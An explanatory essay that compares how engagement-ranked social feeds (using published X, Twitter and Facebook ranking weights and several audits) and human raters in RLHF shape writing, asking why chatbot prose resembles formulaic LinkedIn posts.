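# Engagement-ranked feeds, human raters and the writing style of language models

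## What a feed measures and what a human rater measures

Engagement-ranked feeds and chatbots both depend on records of how people react to text. A social platform such as LinkedIn logs which posts its members like, answer or linger over, and uses the log to decide what each member sees next. A company that builds a chatbot collects people's choices between pairs of answers and adjusts the chatbot to produce more answers like the ones they chose. Many readers immediately recognise the style of posts written with chatbots, which has much in common with the style that was already popular on social platforms. There are two possible explanations for this similarity, and both depend on what these records measure.

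### The ranked feed

A feed is the column of posts that a user scrolls through on opening an app. Early feeds held posts from the accounts the user followed. The Knight First Amendment Institute's essay *Understanding Social Media Recommendation Algorithms* traces two changes since then. First, resharing let posts spread beyond the original poster's followers. Later, platforms began using software to predict which posts a user would react to and show those, regardless of who wrote them. Most platforms now mix these designs. The order of posts matters because few people reach the bottom of the feed. Instagram reported that its users in 2016 saw only 30% of the posts in their feeds.

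*Large Scale Retrieval for the LinkedIn Feed Using Causal Language Models*, a paper by LinkedIn staff, describes a first stage that selects 2,000 candidates from several million in a few milliseconds, before LinkedIn ranks them. Search Engine Land's *LinkedIn updates feed algorithm with LLM-powered ranking and retrieval* reports that the new system, which serves 1.3 billion members, uses what people read, like and discuss.

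Engagement is the record of a user's reactions to posts, such as likes, replies, reposts, clicks and viewing time. The Knight First Amendment Institute essay confines the term to scores built from "the moment-to-moment actions of the user", and explains why platforms rely on them. Executives may care about advertising revenue or contented users who come back next year, but neither goal is enough for a program to decide which post to show a user third. Whether the user likes or clicks on a post gives the program a measurement for every post it shows. Engagement-based ranking orders a feed by the reactions the software predicts each post will get from that user, usually combined in a weighted average.

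*Quantifying attention via dwell time and engagement* (Lin, Pennycook and colleagues, 2022) divides engagement into two stages, "try" and "buy". A person first slows down over a post, then likes it, shares it or moves on. The researchers had 628 Americans scroll through 120 real posts on a mock social media site, timed how long each post stayed in view, and recorded which ones people said they would like or share. For each standard deviation increase in sensationalism, people viewed a post for about 4% longer, but the odds that they would like or share it fell by about a fifth. Credible posts got less viewing time and more likes. The likes and shares were hypothetical, and people may behave more soberly in a study than on their own phones, so the findings about likes and shares are less certain than those about viewing time. Viewing time and likes both count as engagement, but a platform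 that ranks by one may favour different posts from a platform that ranks by the other.

A post's position in the feed also affects how long people spend on it, so some of what looks like a judgment of the post only reflects where it appeared. In a pilot with 876 people on the same mock site, *Yourfeed* (2022) found that people spent the most time on the top post and the least on the bottom one.

### Wanting and choosing

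Economists call a preference inferred from what people do a revealed preference, and one that people report when asked a stated preference. *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) illustrates how the two can differ with the example of a party guest who has eaten nearly all the potato chips in a bowl. The host concludes that the guest loves them and refills the bowl, but the guest is hoping that someone will take it away. If the bowl had held salad, the host would probably have been right. The host is using the amount eaten as a proxy for the guest's enjoyment. A proxy is a measurable quantity that someone optimises in place of the thing they want.

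Kleinberg and colleagues turn the party example into a small mathematical model. A user sees posts one at a time. After each post, the user, on reflection, still wants more with probability *q*. With probability *p*, the post triggers an impulse and the user goes straight on to the next one without reflecting. If *p* is zero, longer sessions mean a higher *q*, so the platform can treat time spent as a measure of satisfaction. If *p* is above zero, the platform cannot tell from session length alone whether *q* or *p* went up. In the model, a user who has had enough will still look at *p*/(1 − *p*) further posts on average, which is one post if half of all posts trigger the impulse and nine if nine in ten do.

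The obvious remedy is to ask users what they want to see. *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (2023) did this with Twitter users, who each rated about twenty tweets. A "yes" scored 1, "indifferent" 0 and "no" −1, and the ten highest-scoring tweets made up an alternative timeline. That timeline was less angry and less partisan than the engagement-based one. People may answer as the reader they would like to be, but the experiment shows that the choice of measure changes what users see.

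Explanations differ for why platforms keep using engagement. The young American adults in *Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation* (2026) attributed it to the platforms' incentives. A second essay from the Knight First Amendment Institute gives the same explanation, describing session length and return visits as attention that companies can sell to advertisers. Kleinberg and colleagues think that even a platform run only for its users' happiness would make the same mistake if it relied on their behaviour to judge what they wanted. Both explanations can be true, but the second is the one that applies to chatbots, because nobody sells advertising against a rater's choice between two answers, yet the company draws the same sort of inference from it.

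### Base models and the rater's task

A language model produces text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. A base model has been trained only to do this, on an enormous body of writing. If you give it a question, it may answer, or it may continue with five more questions, as in an exam paper. Post-training is everything developers do afterwards to turn it into an assistant. They typically train the model on examples of good answers first, then tune it on people's preferences between answers.

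The best-known method for the second step is reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. Nobody can write down a formula for a good answer, but Lambert (2025) points out in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that people can recognise the better of two answers far more easily than they can write a good one. Developers therefore collect comparisons and use them to train a reward model, which gives any answer a score. They then tune the language model to produce answers that score highly. In Interconnects' *Why AI writing is mid*, Lambert writes that the chatty style of current assistants comes almost entirely from post-training. The essay includes no measurements to support this, but Lambert works on training such models himself, and his judgement is a good reason to look closely at what raters do.

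A rater is a person who judges answers to produce this training data. A rater might compare two answers to a prompt asking for an explanation of the moon landing for a six-year-old, an example from the lecture slides *An introduction to reinforcement learning from human feedback and post-training*. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) includes the guidelines for one large project at the chipmaker NVIDIA, with over 6,400 raters. These raters may search the web but may not consult a chatbot. They mark one answer as slightly better, better or much better than the other, or declare neither valid; the form has no option for a tie. They also write a reason of 10 to 50 words. The guidelines rank overall helpfulness first, then correctness, then clarity, which includes readable layout, and use length only as a tie-breaker.

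At least two other people judge the same pair independently. The project averages the three verdicts that agree best, or discards the pair if even those three are far apart. Other projects simplify the judgement further. Lambert describes an early one that offered raters eight grades of preference but trained its reward model only on which answer they preferred. He adds that the preferred answer may not be good, because it was only judged better than the other answer shown, and both may have been wrong.

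The time raters spend on each task varies widely. Raters for *HREF* (2024), a test of how well models follow instructions, spent about three minutes on each comparison. Three postgraduates rating for *Elephant in the Room* (2024), a study of reward models, earned five cents a sample and were expected to take 20 seconds on each, which works out at $9 an hour. Both were research evaluations, so neither figure shows the pace at a commercial data supplier. Search Engine Land's *Google search quality raters shift focus to chatbot response rating* gives a closer indication. It reports limits of between 60 seconds and several minutes per task, and raters who said they were guessing because they had no time to check. In the NVIDIA data, the average conversation and its two answers total about 6,000 characters, which takes about four minutes to read at an ordinary pace, so a rater with one minute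 would have to skim.

| | Reacting to a post | Rating two answers |
|---|---|---|
| Who responds | Any user, unpaid, acting for themselves | Usually a paid worker with written guidelines |
| How quickly | Within seconds | From about 20 seconds to several minutes |
| To what | One post in a long feed | Two answers to the same prompt, side by side |
| What the operator infers | This user wants more posts like this one | The chosen answer is better, and so are answers like it |

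Rating an answer is less like liking a post than it first seems. A like is quick, but a rating can take three minutes. A rating is also closer to a stated preference than to a revealed one, since somebody has asked the rater which answer is better and supplied criteria. Haste makes the two more alike. Lambert notes in an essay for Interconnects that companies often pay raters by the item, which gives them a reason to move on from an answer that needs slow reading.

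### A specimen post

The following post is an invention, in a style that anyone who uses LinkedIn will have met.

> I almost didn't hire the best analyst I've ever worked with.
>
> He turned up eleven minutes late.
>
> He had stopped to help a stranger change a tyre.
>
> Punctuality isn't about the clock, it's about what you stop for.
>
> That morning taught me more about patience, judgement and trust than ten years in management.
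>
> Good people are sometimes late for good reasons.
>
> What's the best hiring decision you almost didn't make?

The flat-tyre post opens with a hook, a line that mentions a near-disaster but leaves out the details. Every paragraph is one sentence long. The line about the clock uses the "not X but Y" construction to reject a view that nobody had put forward before stating another. "Patience, judgement and trust" is the list of three. The lesson comes in the next-to-last line, and the post ends with a question to encourage replies. In plain prose, the post would read: "We hired a good analyst who was late for his interview because he had stopped to help someone with a tyre."

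Most of this is older than chatbots. Boing Boing's *Broetry is the perfect blogging format for the age of Trump* (2017) mocked LinkedIn posts made of single-sentence paragraphs five years before ChatGPT appeared. One writer of such posts claimed they averaged about 4,000 engagements each, and imitators followed. *Broetry*, a glossary entry from Hootsuite, which sells social media tools, describes a format with a line break after every sentence, a hook, an inspirational lesson and a request to like or comment. Careers offices teach a milder version. Grinnell College's *Writing a Compelling LinkedIn Post* tells students to begin with a hook, such as a surprising lesson from their experience.

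Neither recipe mentions "not X but Y" or the list of three. The first appears in a complaint about chatbots, Goedecke's *The OpenAI house style is exhausting*, which analyses a Reddit comment that he is sure ChatGPT wrote. He repeatedly finds a short punchy sentence followed by a contrast and a one-line finish. He identified the author from the comment's style, so it is weak evidence about ChatGPT, but his analysis is a good description of what readers object to. The flat-tyre post therefore mixes features with a documented history on LinkedIn and features that people associate with chatbots, and an explanation for one group may not apply to the other.

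### The claim and its two explanations

House style is the usual term for the words, constructions and layout that a model, or many models, use far more often than human writers do. AI slop is a harsher term, for low-effort generated content that looks polished and has little to say. The claim that connects them to feeds and raters has four links:

1. Feeds reward certain posts. Posts with features like those of the flat-tyre post draw more recorded reactions, and so reach more people.
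2. Raters reward similar features when they choose between two answers.
3. Training enlarges that preference, so that a slight lean among raters becomes a strong habit in the model.
4. The output becomes recognisable, because the habit recurs across so much text that readers learn to spot it.

Any of these links could fail while the others held. Raters might like a tidy layout in an answer about tax but have no liking for hooks, and then the second link would hold for only part of the style. If the third failed, models would use the favoured constructions only a little more than people do, and hardly anyone would notice.

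Even if all four hold, they don't explain how the feed and the model come to resemble each other. One explanation is shared human taste. People in a hurry like text that is easy to take in and has some punch, and they show this both when they scroll and when they rate. On this view the feed doesn't influence the model, and each system picks up the preference separately from the same readers. The first item on Goedecke's list of suspected causes, human raters "who like punched-up responses", is an explanation of this kind.

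The other explanation is that votes from platforms, or clicks from chatbot users, go directly into the training data. Many chat applications collect such clicks, some by showing two answers and asking which is better, others by offering a thumb up or down. Lambert writes that whether the company uses the clicks to train later models or only to compare versions depends on the application. The makers of the image generator Midjourney do train on users' selections.

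Shared taste and direct transmission can both be true of the same model, and their effects can look identical in a finished paragraph. The difference would show if every platform and chat application stopped recording likes, votes and clicks while companies went on hiring raters as before. The next generation of models would then write much as the present one does if shared taste is the whole explanation, but their style should begin to drift if direct transmission matters.

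## How a feed turns predicted reactions into a ranking

Outsiders can follow the ranking on X, formerly Twitter, in more detail than on any other large platform. Engadget's *X's 'open source' algorithm isn't a win for transparency, researchers say* (2026) describes X as the only major social network to have made parts of its recommendation code public. The company first published code in March 2023 and released a large update in September 2025. In January 2026 it published a rewritten system in a separate repository, which it updated in May and August. Numbers taken from one release may not apply to the next.

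### From candidate posts to a finished feed

The September 2025 code is a good place to see the whole sequence because Bekavac and Mayer (2026), of the University of St. Gallen, have audited it. They started from the feed that users see and worked backwards through about 615,000 lines of code to find what produces it.

When a user opens the "For You" feed, the software first gathers about 1,700 candidate posts. According to X's description of this repository, about half of the posts come from a search of accounts the user follows. Most of the others come from strangers, whom the software finds through models of the user's interests and past interactions. The software then drops duplicates, posts the user has already seen and anything more than 48 hours old.

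Next, a model estimates 15 probabilities for each remaining post, such as the chance that this user will like it or reply to it. The model learned to do this from records of how users reacted to earlier posts, according to a Knight First Amendment Institute essay on Twitter's 2023 release. If posts with hooks or one-sentence paragraphs have drawn more reactions, the model can learn to predict more reactions to the next such post, without anyone at the company having to write a rule in favour of those features.

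The software then combines the probabilities into one number:

**score = sum of (weight × predicted probability), over all the reactions the model predicts**

The company chooses a weight for each reaction. A positive weight raises the score of a post likely to draw that reaction, and a negative weight lowers it.

In the 2025 code, the default settings then multiply a post's score by 0.75 if the user does not follow its author, and by 0.75 again if the post is a reply. A stranger's reply that scored 0.80 would fall to 0.45. Filters can then remove posts that Grok, X's language model, has labelled as spam, gore, violence or adult content. Grok can also attach a "slop score" to each post, although Bekavac and Mayer found no definition of slop in the release. Finally, the software mixes the ranked posts with advertisements, suggested accounts and other modules.

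### The weights Twitter published in 2023

According to the Knight First Amendment Institute essay, the 2023 release was the first time a major platform had published its engagement formula. Twitter's engineers kept the weights separate from the code and changed them often, and the company had already replaced the published set once by the time the essay appeared. Landian News' *Twitter Updates Recommendation Algorithm Weights Under Elon Musk's Leadership* lists the replacement values, and Tweet Hunter, which sells tools to people who post on X, explains what each one measures.

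| Predicted reaction | Weight | Multiple of a like |
|---|---|---|
| Likes the post | 0.5 | 1 |
| Reposts it | 1 | 2 |
| Replies to it | 13.5 | 27 |
| Replies, and the author engages with the reply | 75 | 150 |
| Opens the author's profile and likes or replies to a post | 12 | 24 |
| Opens the conversation and likes or replies to a post | 11 | 22 |
| Opens the conversation and stays at least two minutes | 10 | 20 |
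| Watches at least half of a video | 0.005 | 0.01 |
| Asks to see less of it, or blocks or mutes the author | −74 | −148 |
| Reports the post | −369 | −738 |

The formula uses the chance that one particular user will like a post or reply to it. It does not count the likes and replies the post has already received, so the table does not mean that one reply counts as much as 27 likes. A 10% chance of a like adds 0.05 to the score, and so does a 0.37% chance of a reply. People reply far less often than they like, so part of the larger weight only makes up for the rarity of replies. X gives the same reasoning in its comments on its newer weights, according to *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, a blogger's walk through the code the company released in August 2026.

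The ratio still matters to anyone deciding how to write a post. Under the 2023 weights, a one-percentage-point increase in the chance of a reply raised a post's score as much as a 27-point increase in the chance of a like. A closing question like the one in the flat-tyre post would therefore have been worth adding even if it led some readers not to press "like", provided it brought in replies.

The formula appears to have left out viewing time, as the Knight First Amendment Institute essay points out. The essay argues that this was a good choice because a feed built on such involuntary signals would promote posts that people stare at but would never choose to share. It also argues that the large negative weights are good because they let users improve their own feeds by marking what they dislike.

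In 2023, the code also multiplied paying subscribers' scores by four for users who followed them and by two for everyone else. According to the essay, these multipliers do not necessarily mean four times or twice the audience. The effect on reach depends on the user and the tweet, and only Twitter could measure it.

### A worked example

Suppose the software is choosing between two posts for the same user. One is a clear guide to filling in a tax form. The other claims that people who need help with a tax form should not be allowed to vote, and its author enjoys arguing with anyone who objects. The probabilities below are invented, but the weights are Twitter's from 2023. The example leaves out profile visits, conversation clicks and video by assuming they are equal for both posts.

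| Reaction | Weight | Guide: chance | Guide: points | Insult: chance | Insult: points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Like | 0.5 | 10% | 0.050 | 4% | 0.020 |
| Repost | 1 | 2% | 0.020 | 2% | 0.020 |
| Reply | 13.5 | 1% | 0.135 | 5% | 0.675 |
| Reply the author engages with | 75 | 0.2% | 0.150 | 1% | 0.750 |
| See less, block or mute | −74 | 0.05% | −0.037 | 0.5% | −0.370 |
| Report | −369 | 0.01% | −0.037 | 0.05% | −0.185 |
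| **Score** | | | **0.28** | | **0.91** |

The insult ranks higher, although the user is less than half as likely to like it and ten times as likely to ask for less of it, or to block or mute its author. Its extra replies add 0.54 points, slightly more than the 0.48 points it loses through extra complaints and reports. Most of its lead comes from the author's habit of answering replies, which adds another 0.60 points.

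Negative weights can reverse this ranking, but only if the model predicts a high enough chance of a complaint. With everything else unchanged, the guide would rank above the insult once the predicted chance that the user responds to the insult by asking for less, blocking or muting rose from 0.5% to about 1.4%. Someone who finds the insult unpleasant but scrolls past without pressing anything doesn't affect this calculation.

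### What X has published since

The weights in the table are Twitter's from 2023. In their audit of the September 2025 release, Bekavac and Mayer could identify which reactions the software predicts, but not which ones X rewards. They found 30 weights, all with a default value of zero. These cannot be the values X uses, because every post would then score zero. X sets the real values while the system is running and did not include them in the release. Most of the 30 weights can take any value from −10,000 to 10,000, so the range does not show whether a reaction raises or lowers a post's score.

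The same release still contained files from 2023 that the newer system no longer used, with references to the old ranker's 17 engagement weights. Anyone who searched the code for "weight" could have taken the old weights for current settings. Bekavac and Mayer avoided this mistake by checking whether the running system could reach each piece of code. They also point out that, with any release, outsiders cannot confirm that the company runs the code it publishes.

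The repository that X opened on 20 January 2026 contains a different ranker, which the audit did not cover. In the documentation, as updated on 15 May, X (2026) says it has "eliminated every single hand-engineered feature". Engineers used to choose which facts about a post and its author to give the model. Now a transformer, the type of neural network behind chatbots, learns from each user's history of likes, replies and shares. X adapted it from Grok-1, an earlier version of its language model. According to the documentation, the transformer predicts reactions rather than judging a post's quality, and the score is still a weighted sum of those predictions. A separate service handles tasks such as detecting spam.

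The documentation lists 15 predicted reactions, which now include time spent on a post. But X did not disclose the weights in the January release (PPC Land, 2026). The May update added a small trained version of the model and a program for running it from start to finish, so outsiders could see the method work on a smaller scale.

According to *Копирование ссылки ценнее лайка в 40 раз* (Antipov, 2026), the working weights were released on 13 August 2026. Social Media Today gives the main values. A like is still worth 0.5 and a repost 1, but a reply has dropped to about 5. Quoting a post or sending it in a private message also adds about 5, and following the author adds about 4. Copying the link to a post adds 20, the most of any positive reaction listed. A block subtracts 31, "not interested" 43, a mute 59 and a report 234.

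*A Like Is Worth 0.5* counts about sixty predictions in the August code. Each second of expected viewing time adds 0.004 to a post's score, so viewing time now counts slightly. Several adjustments then change the order. A second post by the same author keeps 62.5% of its score and a third post keeps about 44%, which stops one account from filling the feed. The system can also lift one little-seen post by an author with fewer than 1,000 followers to around fifteenth place. It selects 50 posts but shows only 35, so it has spares if the final checks remove some.

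Nikita Bier, X's former head of product, wrote in August that the reply predictor had been the largest contributor to ragebait, meaning posts designed to make people angry. Engadget's *Study finds X algorithm prioritizes ragebait that disproportionately impacts Democrats* (2026) quotes him as saying that angry replies were causing people to see more such posts. X responded by giving extra weight to expected replies when the post comes from a friend. Bier called this a "15x boost", but according to *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, the code adds 15 to the usual weight of 5 for original posts when the user and the author follow each other, a fourfold increase.

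Scoring the tax posts with the August weights shows how much depends on these choices. The calculation below uses the same invented probabilities and counts every complaint short of a report as "not interested". It omits the separate reward for replies that the author engages with, because the main published values do not include one, and ignores the remaining predictions.

| Weights | Guide | Insult | Ranks first |
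|---|---|---|---|
| Twitter, 2023 | 0.28 | 0.91 | Insult |
| X, August 2026 | 0.08 | −0.04 | Guide |
| X, August 2026, user and author follow each other | 0.23 | 0.71 | Insult |

The posts and the user's expected behaviour are the same in all three rows. The guide wins in the middle row because replies have lost more of their value than complaints have, and it loses again when the reply weight rises to 20. The results could differ with real probabilities, especially if people often copied the link to the guide. But the example shows that a feed can rank by engagement without always favouring the post that starts an argument. The August values may be out of date, since platforms change their weights often.

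### Facebook and LinkedIn

The other well-documented set of weights is Facebook's, which The Wall Street Journal published in 2021 from leaked internal documents. The weights were behind a change announced in January 2018, when the company said its feed would favour "meaningful social interactions", meaning exchanges between people, especially friends and family, over passive reading and watching. A like was worth one point, an emoji reaction or a reshare without added text was worth five, and a substantial comment was worth 30. Facebook then multiplied the points according to how closely the two people were connected.

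Thirty to one is close to the 27 to one that Twitter published five years later. Both companies had decided that writing something shows more interest than pressing a button. That is reasonable up to a point, but a formula based only on the type of reaction gives a furious comment the same weight as a grateful one. Facebook had the same problem with its emoji reactions. The Washington Post reported in 2021 that each of them, including the angry face, had once counted for as much as five likes, and that the company had cut the angry face's weight to zero by September 2020.

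LinkedIn has disclosed less. *LiRank*, a 2024 paper by its engineers, describes a ranker that predicts whether a member will like, comment on, share, click on or spend a long time on a post, then adds up the predictions with weights, much as X does. LinkedIn has since introduced the newer system that Search Engine Land described. It has not published the weights for either system, so the person who wrote the flat-tyre post cannot know how many likes a comment is worth.

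## What engagement ranking rewards in a post

Outsiders can study what a platform's ranking favours without knowing its weights by comparing a user's ranked feed with the posts the same user would have seen in chronological order. The two usual claims are that ranking rewards emotion, above all anger, and that it rewards formula, such as a hook, a list or a request for comments. The flat-tyre post follows the formula almost line by line, but nobody in it is angry, so evidence that anger spreads does little to explain why someone would write it.

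### Anger in the ranked feed

In February 2023, Milli, Carroll and colleagues audited Twitter's feed ranking for *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*. They had 806 American users install a browser extension that saved the first ten tweets Twitter's ranking picked for each of them, and hid those tweets during collection. At the same time, the researchers fetched the ten latest tweets from accounts each person followed. Participants then rated both sets, shuffled together, without knowing which feed a tweet came from.

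The table gives the differences in standard deviations, a measure of how widely ratings varied among the chronological tweets.

| What participants rated | Ranked feed compared with chronological |
|---|---|
| Anger the author expressed | +0.47 |
| Anxiety the author expressed | +0.23 |
| Sadness the author expressed | +0.22 |
| Partisanship | +0.24 |
| Hostility to the reader's or author's political opponents | +0.24 |
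| Anger the reader felt | +0.27 |
| Happiness the reader felt | +0.12 |
| Reader's view of the other political side | −0.17 |
| Wish to see such tweets, all topics | +0.06 |
| Wish to see such tweets, politics only | −0.18 |

If anger ratings followed a bell curve, a gap of 0.47 standard deviations would make the average ranked tweet angrier than about 68% of chronological ones. Among political tweets the gap was 0.75, which would make the average ranked tweet angrier than about 77% of chronological ones.

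The last two rows of the table show that users slightly preferred the ranked tweets overall, but wanted the political tweets in the ranked feed less than those in the chronological feed. Twitter's internal tests had shown that people spent more time on the platform with the ranked feed, so time spent was a poor proxy for what these users said they wanted to read about politics.

Readers' own politics could have biased their ratings, so the researchers also had GPT-4 label the tweets and got similar results. Participants were younger and more often Democrats than Twitter users in a national survey, and the study captured only the top of each feed at one moment.

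### Replies to posts people dislike

*Value misalignment in X’s feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions* (Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues, 2026) compares X's ranking with the values people say they hold. In September and October 2024, the researchers surveyed 715 American users on 19 basic values, including tradition, security and caring for others. They used a language model to label the values expressed in posts from the accounts each person followed, then estimated which values made a post more likely to reach that person's "For You" feed.

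The study measured agreement with a rank correlation, which is 1 when two orderings match, −1 when one reverses the other and 0 when they are unrelated. People's stated values correlated at 0.302 with the values in posts from accounts they followed, so people had chosen accounts that broadly suited them. The correlation with the values X amplified was −0.150, so X tended to pick the posts from those accounts that suited people less. This tendency was weak on average and differed by party.

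| Stated values compared with values in | Democrats | Republicans |
|---|---|---|
| Posts that X amplified | −0.229 | −0.041 |
| Posts the person liked | 0.254 | 0.222 |
| Posts the person reposted | 0.408 | 0.284 |
| Posts the person replied to | −0.070 | 0.056 |

In a second study, the correlation for amplified posts was −0.199 among Democrats and 0.037 among Republicans. The mismatch is therefore well supported for Democrats but close to zero for Republicans.

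Epstein and colleagues suspect that replies explain it. People like and repost what they agree with, but they also reply to argue. Replies made up only 6.8% of the reactions the researchers recorded, but a predicted reply had counted far more than a predicted like in Twitter's published weights. A ranker that learns from argumentative replies will show people more posts to argue with. The correlations for likes and reposts contradict Stanford HAI's *Your ‘For You’ Algorithm Disagrees With You* (2026), the university's own summary of the research, which makes the broader claim that users engage more with content they disagree with.

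The explanation is still a hypothesis. The analysis of personal reactions covers 961 events from 149 people. If 6.8% of those events were replies, it would include only about 65. Epstein and colleagues call for an experiment to test the mechanism. Nikita Bier's remarks about the reply predictor and ragebait support their explanation. The party gap is harder to explain. In *X's Algorithm Feeds Off Ragebait and Impacts Democrats More, Study Finds* (2026), Epstein told 404 Media that X may carry more right-wing material, or that Democrats may be more willing to engage with posts they disagree with.

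An audit with artificial users suggests that a user's own replies cannot fully explain why X's ranked feed shows them more toxic and polarising posts. In *Using AI Agents to Automate Black-Box Audits of Personalization Algorithms at Scale*, Morosini, Cen and colleagues (2026) ran 1,120 accounts on X for 24 days in November 2024. A language model controlled each account according to one of 14 personas built from census data and a survey of political types. The accounts saw more than 200,000 posts, and the "For You" feed contained more toxic, polarising and right-leaning material than the chronological feed. The accounts could only like a post, follow its author, read the replies or move on, so X had no angry replies from them to learn from. The ranker could still have learned from how real users responded to the same posts.

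The audits compare feeds, while other research looks at which posts spread, without separating the ranker's effect from the readers'. Rathje, Van Bavel and van der Linden (2021), in *Out-group animosity drives engagement on social media*, analysed 2.7 million Facebook posts and tweets by American news outlets and members of Congress. Each extra word that referred to the other political side, such as an opposing politician's name, was associated with 67% higher odds of the post being shared. The average effect was 4.8 times as large as that of a negative emotional word. But a post can name an opponent because something important has happened. One of the most widely shared examples in the study, with 82,886 shares, announced that President Trump had been impeached.

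### Headlines, hooks and closing questions

Headline tests offer controlled evidence on formulaic writing. A website writes several headlines for one article, shows each to a random share of visitors and counts the clicks. Since the article stays the same, any difference in clicks beyond chance comes from the headline. Upworthy, a site famous for clickbait, ran these tests continually from 2013 to 2015. Matias, Munger and colleagues made the records public in *The Upworthy Research Archive, a time series of 32,487 experiments* (2021).

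Matias and colleagues later reported, in a correction to the archive, that faulty randomisation may have affected 7,004 of the archive's tests (22%), all run between 25 June 2013 and 10 January 2014. Their best guess, given on the Upworthy Research Archive (2024) website, is that a server storing copies of pages showed everyone the same headline until the copy expired, then switched to another. If so, the headlines in a test ran at different times, and one could win because it ran at a busy or receptive hour.

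*Statistical Foundations of LLM-based A/B Testing* (2026) excludes the suspect tests and identifies 417 that compare a headline that is a question with one that is not. In the larger set these come from, a typical headline had about 3,200 views. If 1.5% of viewers click, chance alone could easily produce a gap of 0.6 percentage points between two equally good headlines, or 40% of the click rate, so a single test can detect only a very large effect. Pooling 417 such tests would shrink that margin to about 0.03 points, enough to detect a change of around 2% in clicks if questions had a similar effect in each test. An archive of thousands of tests is therefore much better evidence than one marketer's experience.

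Even a precise answer would apply only partly to the flat-tyre post. An editor who turns a headline into a question usually changes other words too, so the comparison measures the effect of the whole rewrite. A question in a headline is also meant to draw a click from someone who wants the answer, while one at the end of a post is meant to draw a comment from someone who has already read it. The post's hook is more like a headline, because LinkedIn hides the rest of a long post until the reader clicks to see more.

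Upworthy's tests are also limited as evidence because they often compare one clickbait headline with another, so they show less about how the style would fare against plain writing. *How A/B testing changes the dynamics of information spreading* (2024) attributes the creation of much of what people now call clickbait style to the site, and lists its marks as two-sentence headlines, numbered lists, odd punctuation and chatty, overemotional language. With so many features to examine, some will appear to win by luck. Gligorić, Lifchits and colleagues (2023), in *Linguistic effects on news headline success*, guarded against this by publishing their hypotheses before they had access to most of the data.

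*Reading dies in complexity* analyses 7,371 headline experiments, with 19,926 headlines, that *The Washington Post* completed between March 2021 and December 2022. Readers clicked more on simply written headlines. This fits the idea that people in a hurry favour text that is easy to take in, and it may help explain the short sentences of the flat-tyre post. It doesn't justify putting each sentence in its own paragraph. Nor does a simple headline have to leave out information, as "Council raises parking charges" shows.

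Claims that hooks, line breaks and requests for comments increase engagement with feed posts usually rest on practitioners' advice, such as the recipes from Hootsuite and Grinnell College and the broetry writer's account of the engagement he or she claimed. None of these sources compares posts that differ only in the feature. The broetry writer's engagement may have come from having many followers or good stories, and people whose broetry failed had little reason to publicise it.

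The ranking weights favour a closing question only if it brings replies, which remains to be shown. A proper test would show the same post to two random groups of followers, with the question in only one version, and count replies, complaints and likes. The benefit of a hook is more doubtful, because a hook could get more viewing time but fewer likes, as sensational posts did in the experiment by Lin and colleagues.

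### How authors learn from likes

Formulaic writing can spread even if nobody knows which parts of the formula work. An author who gets unusually many likes for a post will probably try something similar again, and other authors will copy what they see succeeding. Brady, McLoughlin and colleagues tested both processes on outrage (anger at a moral wrong combined with a wish to blame or punish) in *How social learning amplifies moral outrage expression in online social networks* (2021).

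The researchers trained a classifier on 26,000 labelled tweets to recognise outrage, then collected 12.7 million tweets by 7,331 users. Half of these users had tweeted about Brett Kavanaugh's confirmation to the US Supreme Court, and half about a passenger whom United Airlines had dragged off a plane. The second group was less political. For each user, the researchers examined whether likes and shares for outraged tweets on one day predicted more outrage on the next day the person tweeted. They adjusted for the user's follower count, tweeting frequency, outrage over the past week and feedback on other tweets.

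When the feedback for outrage doubled, people wrote 2–3% more outraged tweets on the next day they tweeted. This small increase can't be assumed to keep compounding, because recent feedback had less effect on people who had been tweeting for longer. They may already have learned what their followers liked.

Reinforcement learning explains behaviour of this kind through surprise. A learner expects a certain reward, compares it with what arrives, and adjusts:

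**new expectation = old expectation + learning rate × (reward received − reward expected)**

If a user expects 5 likes for an angry tweet and gets 10, the prediction error is the difference, 5. With a learning rate of 0.2, the user would expect 6 likes next time and have more reason to write another angry tweet. Brady and colleagues estimated the prediction error by comparing one day's feedback for outrage with the average of the previous seven days. People in both groups expressed more outrage after getting more feedback than usual, but only those who had tweeted about Kavanaugh expressed less after getting less. The researchers suggest that people learn less from disappointment because a platform shows the likes a post received but cannot show the ones it missed.

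Records of past tweets cannot prove that likes caused the change, so the team ran two experiments with 120 people each. Participants scrolled through 12 tweets from an imaginary network, in which either three-quarters of the tweets expressed outrage or none did. They then chose 30 times between an outraged and a neutral tweet to post, trying to collect as many likes as possible. In the first experiment, outrage earned more likes, and people in both networks came to choose it more often. They also imitated the tweets they had seen. On the first choice, before any likes had arrived, people who had seen the outraged network favoured outrage by odds of about five to one.

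The second experiment is more relevant to LinkedIn. This time, people in the calm network got more likes for neutral tweets, and they learned to choose those. People therefore learned whichever style got more likes. If hooks and one-sentence paragraphs bring likes on LinkedIn, or if authors believe they do, authors could learn those habits in the same way. But the participants were told to seek likes and chose between ready-made tweets, which is easier than learning to write differently.

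Likes also affect how often people post. *A computational reward learning account of social media engagement* (Lindström, Bellander et al., 2021) fitted a reinforcement-learning model to more than a million posts by over 4,000 people on Instagram and three hobby forums. The model assumes that people weigh the effort of posting against the likes they lose by waiting, so it predicts that they post sooner when likes are plentiful. For about 70% of the Instagram users, it explained the timing of posts better than a model without learning. In an experiment with 176 people, changing how many likes they received changed how soon they posted. Well-liked authors therefore post more often, so a successful style takes up more of the feed even if no author changes how they write.

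Under RLHF, language models learn from a reward model's score much as people learn from likes on their posts. Unlike a person, who can decide that a post with 500 likes was embarrassing, the training procedure has only the score.

### Whom users follow, and what happens when the feed changes

In the audit by Milli and colleagues, the engagement-ranked feed was angrier than a chronological feed made up entirely of tweets from accounts the user had chosen to follow. This largely answers the objection that feeds are angry because people follow angry accounts. Anger also fell when the researchers ranked the same tweets by the users' ratings, which is evidence against the possibility that users wanted the angriest tweets from those accounts but had no way to ask for them.

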